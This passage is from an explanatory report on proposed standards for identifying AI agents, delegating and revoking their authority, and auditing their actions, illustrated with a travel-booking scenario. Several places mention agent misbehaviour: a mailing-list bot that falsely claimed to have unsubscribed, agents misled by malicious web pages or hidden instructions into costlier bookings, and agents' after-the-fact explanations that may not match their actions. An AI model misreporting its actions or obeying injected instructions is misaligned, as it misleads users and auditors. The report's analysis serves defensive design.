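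This method is less decentralized than its name suggests, because the hotel still depends on the domain name system and on whoever runs travel.example's website, as in Web Bot Auth. Other kinds of DID keep their documents elsewhere and so depend on other parties. Once the check succeeds, the hotel can return an access token so that the agent doesn't have to sign every request. The draft's example is a bearer token that lasts a day, so anyone who copies it can pose as the agent until it expires. The draft also needs more proofreading, since the identifier in its sample request includes a port number that is missing from the text the agent signs.

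A DID alone doesn't show that Maria asked for anything, but a verifiable credential can. Two employees of the identity company Vouched demonstrated this to a W3C Community Group on 7 April 2026, according to the minutes, W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). They used MCP-I, an identity layer for the Model Context Protocol that Vouched had developed and donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation. In the demonstration, an agent could look for a hammer in an online shop without permission. When it tried to check out, the shop's server blocked the purchase and returned a link to a page showing the user which agent was requesting permission and for what. When the user approved, the system created a time-limited credential that named the agent's DID and the permitted actions. The agent tried again and the order went through.

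This is the closest of the three designs to Tom's signed note at the post office. The shop learns that a user approved this agent for this action, and a signed record of each call remains afterwards. The signatures show which calls the agent made and under what permission, but not its reason for choosing the hammer. A merchant therefore can't use the record to verify that the agent acted with the right intention, although one of the presenters, Dylan Hobbs, suggested that this was possible.

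The same meeting had opened with an example of the difference. A bot had been posting to the group's mailing list despite a ban on bots. One participant emailed it to ask it to unsubscribe, and it replied that it had, but a chair said they had to remove it themselves. Everyone knew which bot it was, so a signature on its reply would not have helped.

The shop also has to decide whose credentials to believe. Anyone can create a DID and sign a statement with it, so a signature from an unknown issuer gives the shop little reason to trust the statement. The Agent Identity Registry Protocol group hopes companies can avoid making an agreement with every partner, but they would still need to agree on a list of issuers or some other basis for trust. The group plans to define "trust levels" and the checks each one requires.

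### One program, many copies

A travel company might run thousands of copies of its booking agent at once. The copies run the same code, but each has a different customer and different instructions. If they all shared one identifier, it wouldn't show which copy was responsible when something went wrong.

OAuth usually identifies software with a client ID. According to an individual draft posted to the IETF in July 2026, an agent platform registers one such ID and then runs many agents under it, perhaps one for each user or task. A service sees the same ID from all of them, so it can't use the ID to give one agent fewer permissions than another or to tell which one misbehaved.

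WIMSE can identify individual copies but doesn't require it. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2025), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, defined a workload as a single running instance of software. Rosomakho and Salowey's later text on identifiers allows a workload to consist of several instances and lets the issuer decide how finely to divide them. Using their patterns, travel.example could name its agent in any of these ways:

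| Identifier | What it names | Problem for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| `spiffe://travel.example/booking` | The booking agent, however many copies are running | Cannot tell the copies apart |
| `spiffe://travel.example/booking/instance/1234` | One running copy | Needs a rule for recognising the other copies as the same service |
| `spiffe://travel.example/booking/sha256/c4db…` | Any copy with exactly this code | The identifier changes with every software update |
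| `spiffe://travel.example/89a6…` | Whatever travel.example has decided | Has to ask travel.example what it means |

The hotel shouldn't solve the problem in the second row by accepting every identifier that begins with `spiffe://travel.example/booking`. Rosomakho and Salowey advise against such prefix matching unless a policy explicitly allows it, because it could let in software the hotel never meant to accept.

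Naming an AI agent's exact code would cover only part of what determines its behaviour, though it could help safety by letting an inspector examine and approve that version. AIMS treats the language model as a separate service that the agent calls. If the provider replaced the model, or the agent received new instructions, its behaviour could change completely while its code and identifier stayed the same.

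*OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes keeping the shared client ID and adding a signed token that identifies the running copy of the software. The service could then identify both the software and the copy. The OAuth group is also working on *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), a draft that lets an individual copy present an attestation tied to its own key. In June, participants at an IETF meeting on OAuth asked whether they could settle the agent identity proposals by using WIMSE identities "and be done". According to the minutes, McGuinness's idea is somewhat different because it separates an instance's identifier from that of its class. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups were still discussing the distinction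 at a joint session in November.

### Subagents and lasting owners

Maria's agent may also create a subagent to compare hotels near the station. If the subagent is a separate program, travel.example can give it its own identifier and key. If it is another conversation with the model inside the same program, it may use the main agent's key, and the hotel will see one agent where Maria's company thinks there are two. The cryptography allows either arrangement, so the choice is up to the developer.

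Web Bot Auth lets the main agent add its own signature on top of a subagent's, so the hotel can see that both keys were involved in the request. Meunier and Major stress that the outer signature doesn't express authorization, delegation or consent, so the hotel would need separate evidence that the main agent had passed on any of Maria's authority. Flanagan questions how much the hotel needs to know. Some questions it might ask about a subagent concern permission rather than identity, and not everyone in a transaction needs every answer.

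The subagent may exist for only a few seconds. Even the main agent may disappear when Maria closes the conversation, and its credentials will expire soon after. If the hotel discovers a problem a month later, it needs to find someone it can still contact.

Christian Hommrich, who is developing a DID method called did:trail, points to hosted agents that a platform creates for each session. Hommrich wants the organisation that deploys an agent to register it and sign for it, so that it remains accountable whether the agent runs on Anthropic's platform, Azure or the organisation's own computers. Ni and Liu (2026) discuss extending WIMSE to tie an agent's identity to its owner's. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing systems authenticate software without a durable link to the human who authorised the agent.

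Both the company and the human can reasonably be named as the party the agent acts for, and the hotel may need to reach either. If the agent booked the wrong dates, the hotel should talk to travel.example if a software fault caused the error, or to Maria if she typed the wrong dates. If the credential names only one of them, the hotel can end up contacting the wrong party.

Companies are the easier of the two to name because they already have domain names and official registrations, but these can change hands. Rosomakho and Salowey tell issuers not to give one workload's identifier to another, but if the company that owns travel.example goes bankrupt and someone else buys the domain, the new owner could issue the old identifiers again. The hotel would need to know who controlled the domain on the day of the booking.

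*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a stronger link, with persistent identities tied to physical hardware. This is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one operator pretends to be many separate parties. It would also make a bad reputation harder to escape than under Web Bot Auth, where an operator can move to a new address. But a persistent identifier also makes it easier to track what an agent does.

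### The privacy objection

Flanagan's main worry is that services could use agent identifiers to link a person's activities. People may use agents to find affordable housing, manage an illness or use websites that their disability makes difficult. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. A visit to an airline's website shows that someone is interested in flights, while an agent's instructions might also show that the person has a particular medical condition, has a limited budget and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. No single company needs all of this information, but several could assemble it if they could tell that the same person's agent had visited each of them.

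The risk depends on what the identifier names. If every customer's agent shares a single travel.example key, the hotel and the airline learn only that both dealt with a travel.example customer. If Maria's agent uses `did:wba:travel.example:maria` everywhere, the two companies can match their records of her. Replacing her name with a random number would hide who she is but wouldn't stop the matching. An identifier for each running copy of the agent also allows matching if the copy works only for her and lasts long enough to visit several services.

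The changes that would help a hotel trace an individual misbehaving agent also make it easier to track an individual customer. I don't think any of the proposals fully resolves this conflict, though several reduce it.

Meunier and Major recommend that keys represent a company or a role instead of a person. A hotel then can't tell Maria from travel.example's other customers by the signature alone, but it may block all of them because of one customer's agent. Someone who runs a personal agent from their own domain doesn't get this privacy, because no one else shares their key.

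Another reply is to use pairwise identifiers, which give each service a different identifier for the same person. The hotel might know Maria as 4821 and the airline might know her as 9377, so they can't match her by number, but each can still recognise her when she returns. OpenID Connect already supports this for people who sign in to websites. It is harder to combine with AIMS, which requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier. The access token could give a different number for Maria at each service while the agent's own identifier stayed the same. If the agent worked only for Maria, the services could match her by the agent's identifier instead. Kasselman and colleagues require deployments to keep a user's identity information from unrelated services, but a company might not realise that this information can include an agent's identifier.

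An agent can also prove that it has authority without naming the person who gave it. Flanagan points out that a service often needs only proof of the authority. In the post office example, Maria could cover her name on the note and leave only an official stamp and the words "may collect parcel 52" visible. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) specifies credentials that allow selective disclosure, which means the holder can reveal some statements and withhold others. Even with the name hidden, two services could match the credential's signature, which is the same each time. An issuer can prevent this by giving the agent a batch of single-use credentials, each with a different key.

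These methods work best while the agent is searching and comparing. The hotel will probably want the guest's name at check-in and a card number for payment, and either is enough to link her to other purchases.

They also leave open who can identify Maria if her agent causes damage. Travel.example could keep a private list connecting its customers to their pairwise identifiers, and open it only for a serious complaint or a court order. The hotel and the airline would then know little about her, while travel.example would have a record of every service her agent had contacted.

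## How would an agent's authority be granted, narrowed and withdrawn?

Suppose Maria lets travel.example's agent book her a weekend trip for at most $800. She has an account with a saved card at bookings.example, which sells flights and hotel rooms. The agent hands the hotel search to a subagent run by another company, scout.example. Even if all these parties can identify one another, bookings.example has to be able to check what Maria agreed to. The subagent should be able to do less than the agent that delegated to it, and Maria should be able to stop them both.

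Maria could give the agent her password. The site then couldn't tell the agent from her, nothing would limit the agent to $800, and she would have to change the password to end its access. OAuth 2.0 exists to avoid these problems, and the main dispute about agents' authority is whether OAuth is enough.

### How OAuth 2.0 grants access

OAuth has four roles. Maria is the resource owner, because the account is hers. The agent is the client, the software that needs access to the account. The booking site is the resource server, which holds the account and carries out requests. The authorization server asks Maria for permission and issues an access token, a short-lived digital credential that states what its holder may do. Another company could run the authorization server, but here the booking site runs its own.

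The agent usually begins by opening a page from the authorization server in Maria's browser. Maria signs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and the page lists the permissions the agent has requested. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code. The agent proves its identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to each request to the booking site.

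The token often contains a signed list of facts, called claims. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which reuses OAuth for agents, identifies Maria in the subject claim (`sub`) and the agent in `client_id`. The audience claim (`aud`) names the service that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the token's expiry time. The `scope` claim lists permissions, usually as short labels such as `hotels.search`. The booking site checks the signature and compares the claims with the request.

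A label has no obvious way to express a limit such as "at most $800". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client ask for permissions with structured fields, such as an amount and a currency, but the agent and the site have to agree on what each field means.

Some assumptions that worked well for ordinary apps also work less well for agents. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that under OAuth a person consents once, after which an agent may make hundreds of calls that the person never anticipated. OAuth developers have also traditionally registered each client with each authorization server in advance, but an agent may discover a new service halfway through a task. Hardt (2026), who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, adds in *AAuth Protocol* that GitHub does not recognize a client ID issued by Google.

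Maria's agent could also become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its permissions. If it is allowed to cancel bookings, for example, someone could trick it into cancelling a stranger's. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that the site has to check both that the agent may cancel bookings and that the booking is Maria's. Giving the agent all of Maria's permissions is a poor shortcut, because anyone who took over the agent could then do everything she can.

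### Handing the hotel search to another company

The agent shouldn't send its own token to scout.example, because the subagent could then book rooms as well as search for them. It can instead use token exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent sends the authorization server its own token, a credential that identifies the subagent, and a request for hotel search only. If its policy allows the exchange, the server returns a new token with an actor claim (`act`) that names the subagent as the party now acting for Maria.

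Once the subagent has found a room, the agent books it. The booking site may use several internal programs to check availability, charge the card and send the confirmation. If these programs passed the agent's access token to one another, an attacker who found it in a log file or crash report could start another booking or raise the price. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which covers one transaction with fixed details and doesn't work as an access token.

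In simplified form, with illustrative times and prices, the tokens look like this:

| | Agent's token | Subagent's token | Transaction token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Client (`client_id`) | travel.example's agent | travel.example's agent | travel.example's agent |
| Actor (`act`) | None | scout.example's subagent | None |
| Audience (`aud`) | bookings.example | bookings.example | The site's internal programs |
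| Permission | Search and book, at most $800 | Search for hotels | Book this room for $430 |
| Lifetime | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

If scout.example passed the search to yet another company, the server could put one actor claim inside another, so the token listed everyone in the chain. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors are listed for information, and the site should base its decision on the current actor.

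So far a single authorization server has issued everything. Suppose the subagent also needs Maria's member prices at a hotel chain that has its own authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend "chaining", in which the subagent trades its current token for a signed grant addressed to the hotel chain's server, then presents the grant there to get a new token. This works only if the hotel chain already trusts the server that signed the grant. One version of chaining relies on an identity provider that all the servers trust. Such a provider is common inside a large company, but scout.example is unlikely to share one with a hotel chain it has never dealt with.

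### Checking that authority has shrunk

Many of these designs follow a rule called attenuation, under which authority may only shrink as one party passes it to another. The hard part is letting the receiving service check that the rule was followed.

When the subagent presents its token, the booking site can verify the token's signature, audience and expiry time, and check that it permits a hotel search. If the authorization server has tied the token to the subagent's key, the site can also check that the sender holds that key. But the token doesn't contain the agent's token, so the site can't use it to check that the subagent was granted less than the agent, and relies on the authorization server to have done so.

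That is fine while the booking site runs the server. But the hotel chain would be relying on another company's policy. If that company's server mistakenly granted permission to book, its signature would still be valid and the hotel chain would have no way to notice the mistake.

Reece wants any receiver to be able to check, from the authority it receives, that no step exceeds the one before. A token that carries its whole history is one way to do this. The authorization server would sign a first link allowing searches and bookings up to $800, and the agent would sign a second allowing scout.example only to search. The hotel chain could compare the links and reject a second one that added booking.

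*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) puts less in each token, including only a hash, or short fingerprint, of the full set of permissions that Maria approved. A service can check the permissions against the fingerprint only if it has the full set. The hotel chain would see only the narrowed part, so the fingerprint would help mainly in a later audit.

Even a perfect check on each handover wouldn't protect Maria's budget. Suppose the agent hires one subagent for the flight and another for the hotel, each with a limit of $800. Neither limit is larger than the agent's own, so both satisfy the attenuation rule, but together the subagents can spend $1,600. To prevent this, the agent could divide the money in advance, or one party could keep a running total. A site that checks only the tokens it receives has no record of what the agent has spent elsewhere.

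Not everyone agrees that authority should shrink with each delegation. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that asks a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor the original agent could do directly. AAuth therefore has a server acting for the user judge each step, rather than requiring each step's permissions to be a subset of the last. According to the draft minutes of the IETF's agentproto session in July, Justin Richer said that attenuation is often an expansion of rights within a limited scope.

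These examples seem to mix two kinds of authority. The booking service's right to use the payment processor presumably comes from a contract between those companies, while Maria sets the purpose and the maximum price. A standard could require the authority that comes from Maria to narrow without restricting the companies' existing rights. Without such a rule, her protection depends on someone judging well at every step.

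### Asking for approval along the way

Suppose the cheapest remaining trip costs $860. The authorization server can refuse the purchase or ask Maria to approve it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest requesting her approval through CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID Foundation protocol. The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which contacts Maria through a separate channel, such as a phone app notification. If she approves, the server issues a token that allows the purchase.

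Under AIMS, an agent that gets a user's "yes" in its own chat window must still turn that answer into an authorization from the server before it acts. This seems right, because otherwise the booking site would have only the agent's word that the user agreed.

Only the client can start a CIBA request, which is a limitation for agents. Kasselman and colleagues say this doesn't work well when the need for approval arises mid-task, and may require more design work from engineers. For instance, the booking site may detect at payment that the room is non-refundable.

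Controlling an agent's authority is harder when several companies are involved. Reece wants the approval requirement to be part of the delegated authority, so that no intermediary can remove it. Each approval should also cover one exact action and work only once. Maria's approval of an $860 trip to Lisbon then couldn't be used to pay for a different trip, or for the same trip twice. Her signature still couldn't prove that she read or understood the screen.

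All of these limits depend on the agent having no other way into the account. An agent that operates a browser in which Maria is already signed in to bookings.example can book through her session without a token. For users, this may be the most important gap in the scheme. Reece calls such access "ambient authority" and leaves it to whoever designs the agent's environment.

### Taking authority back

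Suppose the booking site's server issued the agent's token at 10:20 and Maria changes her mind at 10:25. The server can stop issuing new tokens immediately. But the existing token lasts an hour, and a site that checks tokens only by their signatures will accept it until 11:20. The subagent's token may also remain valid, because RFC 8693 lets each deployment decide whether cancelling one token also cancels those exchanged for it.

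The site could ask the authorization server about every token before accepting it, which is called introspection. Reece objects that this adds delay, fails when the server is unavailable and, when the site and server belong to different companies, shows the server's owner when and where the agent's authority is used. Reece would instead have sites check a local copy of the revocation information and refuse requests if the copy is too old. With a five-minute limit, a cancelled agent could keep working for up to five minutes. A shorter limit would stop it sooner, but the site would have to turn away legitimate agents whenever updates arrived late.

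AIMS combines short-lived credentials with security notifications. A company that receives notice of a revocation must stop using the affected tokens and any saved decisions based on them. But subscribing is optional, so a company that hasn't subscribed may not learn of the revocation before the token expires.

Subagents make revocation harder because someone has to track which tokens came from which. AAuth assigns much of this work to a "person server", which Maria chooses to represent her. The server records the tokens it issues and passes cancellations on to the services that accept them. If a service doesn't support revocation or doesn't answer, only the token's lifetime limits the damage. Hardt caps that lifetime at one hour for most access and 24 hours for an agent's own identity token.

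AAuth also allows an agent to create subagents but doesn't let those subagents create more. The parent has to request every token for them, so if Maria cuts off the parent, its subagents can't get new ones. A subagent must have the same provider as its parent, so scout.example's program would count as a separate agent with its own grant. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that the person server follow the chain and revoke that grant too.

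At the July session, Pamela Dingle pointed out that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. If travel.example's agent hires scout.example and then shuts down, it can't receive Maria's cancellation or pass it on. Sending revocations to the services that accept the tokens is therefore safer than relying on the agents that hold them.

Another limit of revocation, McGuinness notes, is that it stops an agent from obtaining further authority but doesn't undo completed actions. If the subagent's search has already led to a non-refundable booking, Maria would have to rely on the hotel's cancellation policy to reverse it.

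### What the Model Context Protocol already requires

The released Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification already includes authorization rules. They use selected parts of OAuth 2.1, an update of OAuth that is still an IETF draft (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). The agent's software is the OAuth client, and the MCP server that offers a tool is the resource server.

If bookings.example offered an MCP server, the agent would first contact it without a token. The server would refuse the request and point to a document that names its authorization server. The agent could then identify itself with a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it, so the two companies wouldn't need any prior contact. Maria would sign in and approve the request in her browser. The agent's request must name the MCP server it will use, and that server must reject any token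 issued for another service.

An MCP server also must not pass on the tokens it receives. If scout.example ran one, it would have to obtain its own token for the booking site instead of forwarding the agent's. Dissanayaka explains that if servers passed tokens along, someone could steal them from any server in the chain and reuse them. However, the basic authorization procedure covers only one client and one server, and doesn't specify how Maria's $800 limit would reach the next service.

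MCP lets an agent gain permissions during a task. If an agent that may only search tries to book, the server's response should identify the missing permission. The agent then requests a new token with its old permissions plus the missing one, and Maria may have to approve the request. This lets an agent start with few permissions, but on a long task it could accumulate every permission it has needed, because the procedure has no step for giving one up.

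The Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 28 July 2026 tightened several checks. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new rule that clients must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. If an authorization response names its sender, the client must also confirm that this is the server it expected. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation project that promotes MCP, says the revision adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts. That is reassuring because security engineers know these techniques well, but it also means the revision doesn't solve delegation across several companies.

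Authorization is optional in MCP. Software that supports it should follow MCP's authorization rules when connecting to a server over the web. A server that runs as a local program on the user's computer should instead get its credentials from its environment. The standard procedure uses bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it.

### Is OAuth enough?

As with identity, Kasselman and colleagues would build on existing standards. Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, similarly narrows agents' authority through token exchange without defining new claims. AIMS recognises that an agent has a "mission", meaning the task it pursues, but does not specify how to turn "book me a weekend away for $800" into a list of permissions. A mistake in that step would produce valid tokens that allowed the wrong things.

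McGuinness tries to fill this gap within OAuth. The agent submits a structured description of the task, and the authorization server works out which permissions it needs. Once Maria approves, the server stores the task and its permissions as a lasting record called the mission. Every later token refers to the mission, and the server issues new tokens only while the mission is active. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agent could keep making permitted requests after Maria had abandoned the trip. Under this proposal, she could cancel the mission without having to find and revoke each permission.

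The proposal doesn't include a way to judge individual actions. McGuinness leaves that to a separate layer and recommends adding it for agents that take consequential actions by themselves. The proposal also doesn't standardise how the server turns a task into permissions, so two companies could derive different permissions from the same request.

Hardt's AAuth draft would replace much of OAuth. Each agent has its own key and signs every request. Its mission is a description in ordinary language. In the draft's example, an agent proposes to plan a holiday in Japan for two adults on a budget of around $5,000, producing an itinerary before any bookings. The user can edit the proposal before approving it. The person server computes a hash of the approved text so that it can't substitute another version unnoticed. When the agent later needs access to a service, the person server compares the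 request with the mission and with a log of what the agent has done.

Hardt argues that fixed permissions can't settle questions such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. People have tried before to write such judgements in a form that every company's software could read, but Hardt thinks those attempts failed because the companies never agreed on what the terms meant.

That is a fair criticism of fixed permissions, but AAuth then depends heavily on whoever makes the judgement. This could be Maria or an AI system that reads the agent's explanation of why it needs access. If a malicious web page has misled the agent, that explanation may be convincing but false. Missions are also optional, and the protocol doesn't enforce the list of tools that the user approved. For Maria's budget, a numeric limit that the payment service checks would be safer than a written description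 of a reasonable weekend.

Some of Hardt's case against OAuth is also weaker than it first appears. The AAuth draft objects to bearer tokens, but OAuth has an extension that ties a token to a key, and Hardt recommends that extension for existing systems. Hardt also criticises MCP for relying on a registration method that gives an agent a different ID at each server. MCP deprecated that method in July, two months before the latest AAuth draft, in favour of an ID that an agent can use everywhere. OAuth still lacks a lasting record of the task, and McGuinness agrees with Hardt on that.

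People who favour missions haven't settled which protocol they belong in. *Mission Architecture on AAuth* describes McGuinness's approach as the incremental path and AAuth as a possible fresh start, and calls both early-stage proposals. The series *Mission-Bound OAuth* ends by asking whether OAuth is the right home for missions. At the July session, Ted Hardie warned against using the same token to link a request to a mission and to authorise an action. For example, a hotel search and a hotel payment both relate to Maria's trip, but scout.example should be able to do only the search.

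Stephen Farrell objected at that session that no proof of concept showed anyone could safely pass along such complicated authorization information. His objection applies to all of these designs, and supporters of new work partly concede it. Cullen Jennings, who helped present the agentproto proposal, said that some uses may not be solvable with reasonable security today. Reece writes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company locally check a chain of narrowed authority from another organisation while also supporting revocation and a joint audit.

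The hammer purchase that Vouched demonstrated in April doesn't answer Farrell, because it involved one agent, one shop and one approval. Maria's trip would be a better test. Two companies with no previous relationship would have to handle a subagent that tries to book when it is only allowed to search, two purchases that together exceed $800, and a cancellation that arrives after the first agent has shut down.

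## How would an agent's actions be traced to someone responsible?

Suppose Maria's trip goes ahead, and her card shows two charges from bookings.example: $430 for a hotel room and $430 for a flight. She had allowed travel.example's agent to spend at most $800 in total. The extra $60 could be the fault of travel.example, whose agent made the bookings, of scout.example, whose subagent found the hotel, or of bookings.example, which charged her card.

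Maria could ask the agent what happened. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that its explanation would sound confident but be very weak evidence in a dispute. The model writes the explanation afterwards, and it may not match what the program did.

Each company probably also keeps a log, which is an operator's own record of events in its systems. Logs help engineers find faults, but the operator decides what goes into them and can change them later, just as the post office could tear out the ledger page that Tom signed. The log at bookings.example might also contain only "payment executed", not what Maria asked for.

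An audit trail is a set of records that someone outside the company can check. Maria's bank, for example, could use it to investigate her complaint against the company without taking the company's word.

The IETF's main proposal for such a trail comes from Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* set out the design in May 2026. The September revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, added a dispute much like Maria's. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and has no way to tell which of the three agents to blame when asking for a refund.

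### Four kinds of record

The architecture has four types of audit record:

| Record | What it captures | Example from Maria's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including messages between agents | Maria asks for a weekend trip costing at most $800 |
| Authorization transition | Any change in what an agent may do, such as a grant, an approval or a revocation | The authorization server lets the agent spend up to $800 |
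| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, and its limits | The agent lets scout.example's subagent search for hotels for ten minutes |
| Action | Something an agent did through a tool or service | The agent buys a flight for $430 |

Shared identifiers connect the records. Each record has its own number, the number of the event that led to it, and a trace identifier that is the same for the whole task. The record of the flight purchase would point back to Maria's request and name the agent and the person it acted for. The companies pass these identifiers to one another in the headers of their web requests or inside access tokens. No central system monitors the whole task, so an auditor collects the records afterwards and uses the identifiers to put them in order.

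The sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft are only meant to illustrate the format, but two of them show, probably by accident, how comparing records could reveal a problem that neither shows alone. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 using permission to write to the calendar. In the other, from the same task, the user grants that permission at 10:02, and until then the agent could only read the calendar. An auditor would want to know whether the agent acted too early, had a separate permission, or ran on a computer with the wrong time.

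The draft is less clear about who writes the action records. In its overview, the agent writes them and services produce their own "service records." But its list of record types has no service record, and it defines an action record as one made where the action took effect, which for Maria's flight is bookings.example. This matters if the agent reports a price of $370 but the site charged $430. Elsewhere, the draft tells services to record each request as they received it, whatever the agent reports. That is the right rule, and a finished standard would need to make it a clear requirement.

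### Attestation and receipts

A company could still invent a record or change one later. The architecture uses two existing IETF technologies to make this harder.

Under the RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) framework, when travel.example's agent buys the flight, its computer can produce signed evidence of the software it is running and that software's configuration. A separate service, called a verifier, compares this evidence with reference values and issues a result. The record of the purchase then includes the result or a reference to it. The comparison should reveal any tampering with the agent's program, but an untampered program that misreads a budget would still pass.

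The draft also accepts weaker forms of attestation, including a company's signature on its own claim. An auditor therefore has to check what kind of attestation a record has before relying on it.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) provides registers that reveal tampering. travel.example would sign its record of the flight purchase and send it to a transparency service, which adds the record to a register that only allows additions. The service returns a receipt showing that the record is in the register. If travel.example later changed $430 to $370, the new version wouldn't match the receipt. The company also couldn't show Maria one history and her bank another, because everyone with access to the register should see the same entries.

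Registering a record doesn't show that it was true to begin with, just as a notary who stamps a sealed envelope can confirm the date but hasn't checked the letter inside. Under the draft, companies should register important records before those records leave their systems, or "as soon as network conditions permit". Until then, the company can change a record without anyone noticing.

These protections are also optional. Kühlewind and Birkholz let each auditing system use attestation, registration, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be. The draft says that accountability requires an auditing service independent of the agent, but elsewhere it also allows the company running the agent to record the agent's actions, if the company registers the records with a transparency service.

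The September version adds an option in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. This is cheaper and still gives some protection, because travel.example couldn't secretly change a record that scout.example already had a copy of. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it requires more trust in the companies running the agents. If the IETF standardised all these options, two companies could both truthfully say they followed the standard even if only one kept records that an outsider could rely on.

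### Finding the $60

With a complete set of records, an auditor could distinguish between several explanations for Maria's bill:

| What the records show | Who probably made the mistake |
|---|---|
| Maria typed $900, or approved the extra $60 | Maria |
| Maria typed $800, but the agent requested permission to spend $1,000 | travel.example |
| The subagent reported a room price of $330, while the site listed $430 throughout | scout.example |
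| The permission allowed $800 for the whole trip, and the site accepted both charges | bookings.example, and travel.example for attempting the second purchase |
| The permission allowed $800 for each purchase | Whoever turned Maria's request into that permission |

In most of these cases, the auditor could determine who was responsible by comparing Maria's request with the authorization transition record, which shows what the agent was allowed to do when it made each purchase. If the subagent reported the wrong price, the auditor would instead need the messages between the two agents.

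The draft's sample records aren't yet detailed enough for this. They contain expiry times and permission labels such as `calendar.write`, but no prices or spending limits. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders, and the delegation record has a section for constraints where a limit could go. If the final format left out amounts, an auditor could confirm that the agent was allowed to buy a flight but couldn't explain the $60.

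Even complete records would leave some questions open. Maria may have meant $800 before taxes, while the agent took it to include them. The records would contain her exact words, but those wouldn't settle which reading was right. The auditor may also want to know why the agent bought the second item. The proposed format can include the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write before they act. But the same model writes both the trace and the explanation that Neely warns about, and a receipt for the trace would prove that the text existed, not that it describes the real cause of the purchase.

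The audit would also come too late to prevent the purchase. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system to establish after the fact what happened, and they treat using it to stop an agent mid-task as out of scope.

### Missing records

A company may be more tempted to leave out an embarrassing event than to forge a record of it. Suppose travel.example never records that it hired scout.example. If bookings.example's record of the hotel search names the subagent, the auditor will find no record of who authorized it and can ask travel.example. But if the subagent used the main agent's key, bookings.example's record would name only the main agent, and the auditor would probably miss the omission.

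Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not solve the problems of a dishonest service that refuses to record what happened, operators in every role colluding to deceive the auditor, or "the alignment of the model behind the Agent".

Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal in May, asked how it would preserve a chain of delegation when one step uses cookies or an API key (a fixed secret that identifies a program) instead of OAuth. The September version still relies on OAuth for authority and delegation. If the agent had booked through a browser where Maria was already signed in, the record at bookings.example might look as if she had made the purchase herself.

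### What the records would reveal

A trail good enough to settle Maria's complaint would also contain a lot about her, which could include her requests, her approvals and the personal data the agent handled. Services that shared these records could link her activities in the way Flanagan fears.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to let companies register only a hash of a conversation and keep its text elsewhere. Someone reading the register then couldn't see what Maria wrote, but could still tell that an interaction took place at a certain time. The text can't be recovered from the hash, so if travel.example deleted the conversation, its receipt would prove that a record had existed but not what it contained.

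The draft also recommends hashing the results an agent gets from its tools. Suppose the agent had read a web page with hidden instructions to book a more expensive hotel. The trail might contain only a hash of that page, and the auditor would have to find the same version of the page to discover the attack.

The identifiers that connect the records can also show a service roughly how large a task is, which agents took part earlier and how the work was divided among them. Operators already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, according to Kühlewind and Birkholz.

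The draft suggests several remedies. Companies could encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or use different identifiers for Maria at each service. travel.example could also replace the list of earlier participants with a code that only it can translate, but an investigation would then depend on travel.example's cooperation, even if travel.example was under suspicion. Encrypting the identifiers for an independent auditor seems better, provided the parties can agree on an auditor in advance.

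### Traceability and liability

Flanagan suggests that helping to determine liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. Flanagan's examples are an agent that exceeds a budget, one that buys something its user had ruled out, and one that discloses confidential information during a legitimate task. Knowing who was involved, what authority they had and what they did would presumably help people decide who should bear the loss.

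Records of an agent's actions wouldn't settle who is liable for them. Suppose the records prove that travel.example's agent requested $800 for each purchase when Maria had asked for $800 in total. Her contract with the company and consumer law would determine whether it owes her $60, the full price of the trip or nothing. The contract might say that customers accept the risk of an agent's mistakes, but a court might not enforce that term. Courts in two countries could reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

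Under its proposed charter, an AUDIT working group would supply technical building blocks but would not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks.

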